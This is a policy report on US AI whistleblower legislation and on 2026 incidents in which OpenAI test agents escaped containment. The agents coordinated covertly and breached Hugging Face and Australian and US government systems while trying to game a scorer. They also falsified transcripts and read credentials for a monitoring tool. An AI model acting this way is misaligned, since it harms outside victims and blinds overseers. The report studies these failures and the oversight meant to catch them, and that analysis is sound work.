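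The defence bill then stalled in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that on 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating their version, S.4784, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its version eight days later by 216 to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary of military spending, *Defense, 2027*, also still cites S.4784. As of early December, the Senate does not appear to have voted on the amendment, and no final defence bill appears to have become law.

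Negotiators from the two chambers could still put the whistleblower text into a final defence bill. If they don't, Grassley's bill would have to pass separately before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it will expire, and he would have to introduce it again.

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a 269-page discussion draft. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and accept outside audits, and one section would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would turn leading state laws on transparency, audits and retaliation into national standards.

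The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would "federalize", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Federal whistleblower provisions might therefore replace those in SB 53. The change would benefit a safety evaluator in San Francisco only if the federal protection were at least as strong. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the stronger of the two federal proposals.

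Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports Grassley's bill, told Roll Call that the draft Great American AI Act would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and the labour movement too. The sponsors released the text for comment before introducing it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and do not appear to have formally introduced it since. In September, McDaniel found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but thought the process might not be quick.

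### Why the wording matters

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows the risk of passing a whistleblower law with gaps in it. Many people who work for a publicly traded company are formally employed by a private subsidiary, and the Labor Department interpreted the original law as excluding them. Gitau and colleagues report that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many for this reason.

Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the whistleblower provision, protested that the department was reading it too narrowly. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. In 2014, in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, the Supreme Court held that the law also protects employees of a public company's contractors. Some of the dismissed cases were presumably weak, so the figure does not measure the damage exactly. But the 2010 amendment came too late to be of much help to a whistleblower with a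 good case in 2004.

Gitau and colleagues, who work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the research group Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, see the same problem in how the AI bill treats independent evaluators. An organisation such as METR may test a company's model under an unpaid partnership. If a METR researcher discovers that the company has published only the flattering results and reports it, the bill stops METR from firing the researcher. It does not stop the AI company from cutting off the researcher's access or asking METR to assign someone else, because the company never paid the researcher and so is not their employer.

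The proposed amendment would protect anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. It would also extend the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence the person's work through a contract. Federal law has protected employees of government contractors for similar reasons since 2013. The amendment seems to be one of the most valuable changes, because AI companies increasingly cite outside testing as evidence that their models are safe.

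### The failure to respond

Gitau and colleagues would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". Without those words, an employee could report a substantial and specific danger whatever the company had done about it, as federal employees can. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, that courts would need years to decide what counts as an appropriate response, and that a company could cite any token measure in its defence.

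They overstate what the whistleblower would have to prove when they say it includes both the danger and the inadequate response. The bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that there is an AI violation, so the employee would have to justify the belief, not prove that it was correct.

More seriously, the wording may exclude the earliest warnings, including the kind of internal reports that companies say they want. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model gives effective help with a biological weapon, and tells a manager that afternoon. The company has not failed to respond, because it has not yet had time. If the manager fires the tester on Tuesday, the company could argue that the report described a danger but no violation.

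Deleting the condition looks clearly right. Its purpose, if Congress intended one, is sensible, because AI companies find dangerous behaviour in their models all the time and fix much of it before release, and a regulator has little use for a report about each case. But such a report does a company almost no harm if the danger really is under control.

### State laws, visas and timing

The bill covers breaches of federal law only, while most new AI safety rules come from the states. An engineer who reported that a company had ignored its published safety framework, in breach of SB 53, would also have to show a federal violation or a specific danger. California's section 1102.5 fills this gap for staff in California, but engineers elsewhere may have no similar protection. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to breaches of state AI laws and adding state regulators and attorneys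 general to those who can receive reports.

The proposed amendment would also protect foreign staff. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so losing a job can mean leaving the country and losing years of progress towards permanent residence. Under the amendment, withdrawing a visa petition because a worker made a report would be retaliation. A worker with credible evidence of this could stay and keep working for up to two years, or longer if the complaint were still pending. The protection would begin before the worker won the case, because winning would be of little help to someone who had already had to leave. This may be the hardest change to pass, because it would add immigration rules to a fairly simple employment bill.

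Another amendment would treat punishing an employee within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. Gitau and colleagues take this from a California law, SB 497. It would help a tester who is fired soon after reporting, but a company could avoid this rule by waiting more than 90 days.

Some of the other proposals would copy protections that exist elsewhere. One, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, would ban using contracts to discourage reports, and would have covered OpenAI's exit agreement before anyone tried to enforce it. Another would let a court order a company to keep an employee in their job during the case. Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosures to the public in limited circumstances, such as an imminent and serious danger, but not disclosures of classified information.

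The bill includes no fine, but the proposed amendment would allow one of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. At OpenAI's revenue in August 2026, that would be about $400 million, compared with California's $10,000 maximum for whistleblower violations.

### Double back pay and lost equity

The bill's award of twice the back pay may be less generous than it sounds, because the bill does not specify whether "back pay" includes shares that would have vested if the employee had kept the job. AI engineers receive a large part of their pay in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57% of it in equity.

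Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000 and also receives shares that vest annually. Each year's shares were worth $300,000 when the company granted them, and their price has since doubled. With two years of vesting left, the engineer warns Congress about a dangerous model and the company fires them. They win their case exactly two years later. Courts usually subtract what a dismissed employee has earned elsewhere, so the award depends on whether the engineer has found other work. The table leaves out interest, tax and legal fees.

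| | No new job | New job at the same salary, without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Salary lost | $600,000 | $0 |
| Equity lost | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Double back pay on salary only | $1.2 million | $0 |
| Double back pay on salary and equity | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |

If back pay covers only salary, the engineer who stays unemployed recovers two-thirds of a $1.8 million loss, while the engineer who takes a job at a nonprofit recovers nothing through back pay because the amount to be doubled is zero.

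Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably already lets the engineer claim the shares as ordinary damages, but courts have often treated such losses as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a California court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues would therefore add equity to the definition of back pay. The engineer would then receive twice what they lost, as the bottom row shows. A company could object to this, but the bill already doubles lost salary, presumably to discourage retaliation, and it is odd to double only the smaller part of someone's pay.

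### Objections to the bill

Bullock and Arnold noticed little industry opposition in mid-2025 and thought this might be because the bill requires so little of companies. It does not delay products or prescribe safety practices, and a company can comply by not punishing people who make lawful reports. Some commentators who usually oppose regulation had reacted favourably to similar protections in SB 53.

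The main worry, which Bullock and Arnold share, is that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees take trade secrets to competitors. The bill largely meets this objection by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company. Protecting public disclosures as well would bring the worry back. Gitau and colleagues reply that letting staff warn the public could spare companies heavier regulation, but this may not persuade a company that fears leaks.

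A sceptic could also object that the bill reaches far beyond AI companies. Its definition of AI covers almost any system that learns from data, except common products such as word processors and map navigation. The bill could therefore protect a nurse who reports that a hospital's software seems to be missing cases of sepsis, or a bank clerk who reports a discriminatory lending model. These reports seem worth protecting, but covering them would bring thousands of ordinary employers under a law that Congress has discussed mainly in terms of frontier models.

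Employers might also fear opportunistic reports. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work could report a danger the week before, and a 90-day presumption would make that more tempting. The reasonable-belief requirement screens out invented dangers, but not real ones that an employee reports for selfish reasons. A company could still win if it had good records of the poor work, but it would struggle if it had never written down its criticisms, even if they were fair.

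### Thirty whistleblowers

A ban on retaliation may not be enough to make people come forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what does, using 30 cases chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases come from 15 industries and run from 1978 to 2020, so they all predate ChatGPT.

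Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. They recorded 58 facts about each case, including the whistleblower's position, the wrongdoing, the first and last people the whistleblower told, any retaliation, and the whistleblower's motives. Because whistleblowers have a reason to make themselves sound noble, they compared several accounts and preferred to leave a field blank if they were unsure. Many of their results are therefore ranges. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is between 57 and 67%.

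| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
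| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Motives overlapped, so a person could act from both conscience and resentment. Before reporting, at least 47% faced social pressure, at least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% did not trust anyone to act on their report. Changes to employment law can address retaliation, but they cannot make an official act on a report.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample has serious limits. It includes only people who succeeded in exposing something, so it cannot show how they differ from colleagues who kept quiet. It also favours famous cases. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, which probably explains much of the low figure for anonymity. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so the rate of retaliation among all whistleblowers may be lower.

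The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 70%. And 43% of the cases came from government, including three from the National Security Agency, where disclosing secrets has very different consequences than at a software company.

Other research supports some of the findings. Beri and Baker cite work in which whistleblowers also turned to outsiders over time. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who mostly named integrity, justice and altruism as their motives even though they had filed lawsuits that could earn them a share of the money recovered.

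### Rewards and a staffed office

Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office that pays for useful reports, as the SEC does. Only four people in their sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the modest role of money in the table is weak evidence of what rewards could achieve. They also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

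Beri and Baker rely on an economic model in which the best reward increases with what the company gains by breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting it. Both could be very large in AI, so they suggest paying more than the 10 to 30% of a penalty that the SEC pays, unless the penalties are high enough. The reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and a company could agree to break the law, collect the reward and share the profit.

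Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to compliance unless the office believes them, in which case companies would have less reason to obey the law because they would expect penalties either way. The other common objection is that rewards weaken people's moral motives for reporting. Beri and Baker concede that the experimental evidence on this conflicts but think the benefits of rewards still outweigh the drawbacks. They also warn that suddenly introducing very large rewards might make AI companies more hostile to other rules, such as mandatory audits.

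The bigger difficulty for AI is that the tester who warns about a dangerous but lawful model would earn no reward, because there would be no penalty to share. Even for a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, 30% of the maximum fine would be $300,000, a quarter of the equity that the engineer in the example lost. Rewards could work well for fraud or smuggled AI chips, where penalties can be large. For dangers that break no law, Congress would have to pay a fixed sum from another source, and someone would have to decide which warnings deserved it.

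That would need expert staff. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, and critics say the 30 to 50 employees who sort the tips are far too few. An AI office would presumably receive fewer reports, but its staff would have to understand a model's test results well enough to tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding, and do so in time to act before a release.

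Beri and Baker would also have the office accept anonymous reports and advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report. Grassley's bill creates no such office. It lets an employee write to the Attorney General or any member of Congress, but does not require the recipient to read the letter.

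## The Hugging Face breach and what internal loss of control looks like

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data sets for developers. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour in May and June, but the company did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

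Two documents published on 26 August give the most detail. OpenAI's technical report includes a dated list of events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

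### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards because it could not measure how well a model attacks if the model refused to try.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Only a small number of staff used it. The other agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one.

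Many of the tasks seem to have had no solution. No model had solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An agent stuck on such a task rarely gave up and instead looked for a way to cheat, often through an internal server that supplied software to the sandboxes. There it found messages from other agents. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

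OpenAI thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, they were trying to pass a test, and neither document describes a wish to harm Hugging Face. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and they joined in anyway.

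### What staff saw, and when

On 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note on the software server, asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which team this was or whom the team told.

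On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders investigated and concluded, largely correctly, that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

By then the agents had administrator control of the server. They used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, which set off another alert. This time responders found the unauthorised access, took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. On 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity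 tests on 7 July.

The next day agents reached the internet again and built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed at the time.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

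Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led to the answer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents there had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that OpenAI used to detect intruders. Responders saw no connection to Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company to warn it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not link the two incidents until this conversation. It told the public on 21 July.

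Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. OpenAI halted the active ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family. On 29 July they found another version and shut that down too.

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because staff had the alert and a mostly correct explanation two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is still easy to understand, since a cybersecurity test should produce attacks and an alert about them can look like a sign that the test is working. The decision looks a lot like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, although OpenAI's response after the breach was far from complacent. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

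### What went unmonitored

Before the breach, OpenAI used AI to monitor its agents' chain of thought, or written reasoning, but it focused on agents that staff used for coding and paid less attention to research tests. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

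That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and the next group of agents may behave differently. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody had stopped the test after the alert of 27 June.

More worryingly, the logs themselves may have been inaccurate. OpenAI observed attempts to falsify agents' actions but found that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, at least 96 in all. In one, an agent appeared to run a harmless command, but the transcript showed a result that the command could not have produced. The two findings may concern different sets of logs.

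The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The researchers could not rule out subtler falsifications, which would have been harder to spot. This weakens the argument that fuller records can replace human witnesses as AI does more of the work. A company can store every action its agents take and still have a misleading record if the agents can change what it stores.

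### What METR could investigate

OpenAI let the three investigators work in its offices for six days. They interviewed nine researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. OpenAI did not pay them, but they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol for free.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search, which led them to revise their conclusions substantially. The extra access counts in OpenAI's favour, but the revisions suggest that a short visit with a small sample can give outsiders the wrong picture.

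The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not see it lie, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The investigation's greatest limitation was its scope. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from the later week. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, though the investigators said where they thought it had removed something important.

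The investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did, but almost none of what managers knew. There appears to be no independent account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or of what happened to the observations made in May. An employee who was there could explain both. OpenAI later dismissed METR's contact at the company.

According to The Decoder, METR had made a broader request in July, asking AI companies to log every incident in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions and to have the most serious ones investigated independently. It had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

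### The incidents that came out later

On 8 September, Cross (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Breach Hugging Face and Vandalize a Wiki* that OpenAI agents had also made unauthorised edits to a German wiki. Very little else about that incident is public, and it is not publicly known who first noticed it.

The Australian case is better documented and more serious. In June, OpenAI agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that officials learned of it almost three months after it happened. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify the government promptly after discovering the breach.

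Accounts differ on what data the agents reached. In *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall describes it as government health care records. Smalley and Greig report that the portal held private information but that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. Both may be describing the same data.

*OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (Moon, 2026) reports that outside researchers revealed further incidents that week. On 26 September, *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported that agents had targeted sites run by the Commerce Department, the Department of Education and the SEC during testing. *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act* (Knox, 2026) describes the political pressure that followed the Australian disclosure.

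The public learned of these incidents from a victim, a head of government, researchers and the press. No whistleblower appears to have revealed any of them. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach within a day of discovering it, but the Australian government had to wait much longer. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, as Axios reports.

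### Why staff are the likeliest witnesses

Internal deployment is when a company uses a model in its own work, before or without releasing it publicly. Staff might give an unreleased model a week-long programming task or let it run experiments on other models. Customers don't see how the model behaves, and outside evaluators see only what the company chooses to share.

The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was mainly a subject of research and testing, but the problem also arises in ordinary internal work. In 2026 OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that had got around restrictions while staff were using it. The company withdrew the model and then built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the employee, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions, the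 new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.

In this system the employee is often the first person to learn that something has gone wrong, and sometimes the only one. They know what they asked the model to do, so they can tell whether it exceeded its instructions. They may also be in a hurry to finish the work.

An outside victim can see an attack but may not know where it came from. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence but still had to talk to OpenAI to establish what had happened. If an AI company's agents damage only its own systems, there is no outside victim. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July belonged to OpenAI, and the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to publish the figure.

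Witnesses are easy to identify when only a handful of people use an unreleased model. The first person to notice a problem may also have a job that the law doesn't protect. For example, an engineer who maintains a software server might see agents filling it with messages, but a court might decide that maintaining a server does not make someone a covered employee under SB 53.

### Three ways to lose control

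Internal loss of control means that a company's staff cannot direct, contain or reliably observe a model running on the company's own systems. The events at OpenAI suggest that it usually combines three failures: a model acts outside its limits, staff cannot see what it is doing, and managers either do not learn of it or do not act.

A company can lose containment of its agents, reliable observation of them, or the power to shut them down without losing all three. On 27 June staff could see what the agents were doing, at least in outline, but did not stop them. Between 11 and 13 July the agents were attacking another company, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known. OpenAI could probably have stopped the test at any point if someone had understood the situation and given the order. It lost containment and reliable observation for a time, but it did not permanently lose the power to shut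 the agents down.

The table lists signs an employee might notice. The last column gives the company's duty to report them under SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident. Employees may report more than the company is required to.

| Failure | Sign an employee could notice | Seen at OpenAI in 2026? | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outside its limits | Agents leave each other messages on a shared server | Yes, from May | No |
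| Model outside its limits | An agent reaches the internet without permission | Yes, in May, July and September | Not by itself |
| Model outside its limits | An agent enters another organisation's systems | Yes | Only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe |
| Model outside its limits | An agent copies a model's weights out of the company | No known case | Only if death or bodily injury follows |
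| Staff cannot see | A log shows a result that the recorded command could not produce | Yes, in July | Possibly |
| Staff cannot see | Agents hold credentials for a monitoring tool | Yes, on 19 July | Possibly, if they use them to deceive the company |
| Staff cannot see | Nobody can list every version of a model in use | Apparently, in late July | No |
| Managers do not know or act | Staff explain an alert and let the work continue | Yes, on 27 June | No |
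| Managers do not know or act | Incident leaders have not heard what responders found | Yes, in early July | No |
| Managers do not know or act | The company is slow to tell a victim | Yes, in the Australian case | No |

The "possibly" entries depend on SB 53's rule about models that deceive their developers. A falsified log might qualify, but it would be hard to prove that the falsification showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

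SB 53 covers loss of control by name, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company could therefore be unable to stop a model for a month and owe the state no report if nobody was hurt and none of the other definitions applied. The rule seems poorly suited to giving the state the early warning it wants.

The Act defines incidents by what a model does and the harm that follows, so none of the management failures counts as one. Yet outsiders are less likely to see these failures than any others. Although Hugging Face could detect intruders on its servers, it had no way of knowing that someone at OpenAI had looked at an alert in June and decided to carry on. Any employee could safely report such a decision if it broke a promise in the company's published safety framework.

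Most of the signs in the table have innocent explanations. Models cheat on tests fairly often, and servers break for many reasons. An employee who reported every odd result would soon be ignored. A repeated problem is a better guide than a single odd result, especially if the same behaviour returns after a repair. It is also a bad sign if nobody can say who has authority to stop the work.

### The pauses and the new safeguards

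On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time it had paused any part of AI development for safety reasons. The company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face breach, though the breach had made them more urgent. It had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model posed a Critical cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

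The pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network controls. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that when the company resumed training and internal use, it barred frontier training from the internet.

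In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had tested its new barriers by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Discovering such weaknesses in a deliberate exercise is much better than discovering them from an alert about stolen credentials. But the results also show how hard these models are to contain, since OpenAI had built the barriers they beat with the summer's breach in mind.

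On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which it listed on its *Safety* page. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages.

OpenAI trains models offline during research. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI requires a review and an alignment test before staff can use a model in their own work, then monitors it closely. Public release requires another review and has its own safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

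These measures address real failures. A stop that takes 35 seconds is a clear improvement on a kill switch that does not work, and an automatic stop does not depend on a tired person to act. Control Room should help with searches like the one that found another version of the research model on 29 July.

Speed would have made no difference on 27 June, however, because nobody gave the order. The August plan included a more useful change for that situation. Staff now have 30 minutes after a serious alert to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June responders apparently needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also promised to define who must hear about misbehaving models and who can decide to stop them.

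A rule like this will cause false alarms and interrupt expensive experiments. Managers will be tempted to loosen it if several alerts in a row turn out to be harmless. Outsiders would not easily find out if they did, because OpenAI does not appear to publish how often staff receive these alerts or how they respond.

### Contained failures or a warning of worse?

OpenAI considers the Hugging Face breach an "outlier scenario" produced by several unusual conditions. The agents had impossible tasks and a very long time to work on them, and messages from other agents drew them away from their instructions. They also lacked the protections that customers' agents have. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

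The agents were not trying to take over OpenAI, and there was little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. They exploited specific flaws that engineers could repair. No customer data was affected. Staff shut the agents down once they understood what was happening, and there is no public evidence that the agents resisted.

But OpenAI's own findings suggest that the behaviour was not just an accident of one test. Its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and during one training run that contributed to the research model, the model increasingly probed systems outside its task. More serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. Repairing a server does not change what a model has learned to do when it gets stuck, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI regarded the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

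The hundredfold reduction is also less comforting at this scale, because it would still leave about seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Seven agents might never have built a working message board or found enough help to succeed. But the first message board began with a single note, and companies are running more agents every month.

Mowshowitz made a broader objection in July, when writing about OpenAI's long-running model. He thinks releasing a system gradually is useful if its failures reveal the underlying problem. But if a company only patches each failure as it appears, he argues, it is sitting on a "time bomb", because models will get better at escaping and avoiding notice. The September escape supports his argument, since it happened after a pause, a long technical report and a new set of safeguards. The attempts to falsify transcripts also support it. They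 were clumsy and aimed at a scorer, but a more capable model could use the same skill to deceive people.

These incidents don't prove that a future model will escape permanently or pursue a goal more ambitious than a high score. But 700 agents got into another company's servers in pursuit of a high score, so the lack of a larger goal is not very reassuring. The view that the incidents are a warning of worse to come seems stronger, mainly because the behaviour recurred in different settings and at different companies.

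It could still prove too pessimistic. No escape from OpenAI's systems after 20 September appears to have been reported publicly, and the new safeguards are much stronger than those of July. But Australia did not hear about the June breach for almost three months, and less time than that has passed since September, so a more recent escape could still be undisclosed.

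## Dismissed safety staff at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny this and say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

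### The accord on outside evaluators

OpenAI fired the three researchers at an awkward time. Two days earlier, on 29 September, Greg Brockman had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). One of the accord's four commitments was that companies would partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so a company that ignores them risks embarrassment but not a penalty. On 12 September, Sam Altman had also called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's.

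Koch, the founder of AIWI, and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. This is a little unfair, because a company that works with an evaluator can still decide what to hand over, and a promise to work with one does not let each employee make that decision. But the dismissals could easily weaken the commitment in practice. Evaluators rely on staff to explain what a log means and to mention what the company has left out, and those staff now know that METR's main contact lost his job.

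### What OpenAI and the researchers say

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

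OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that the three dismissed employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not publicly described a specific violation by any of them.

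The researchers gave their side in posts on X and in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, published on 8 October. The table shows what each says the company told them and how each replies.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by their account | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; METR's technical contact | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
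| Balesni | Alignment tests; an agreement between companies on monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | Safety cases | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

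Korbak says the head of safety told him the reason for his dismissal in a meeting, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

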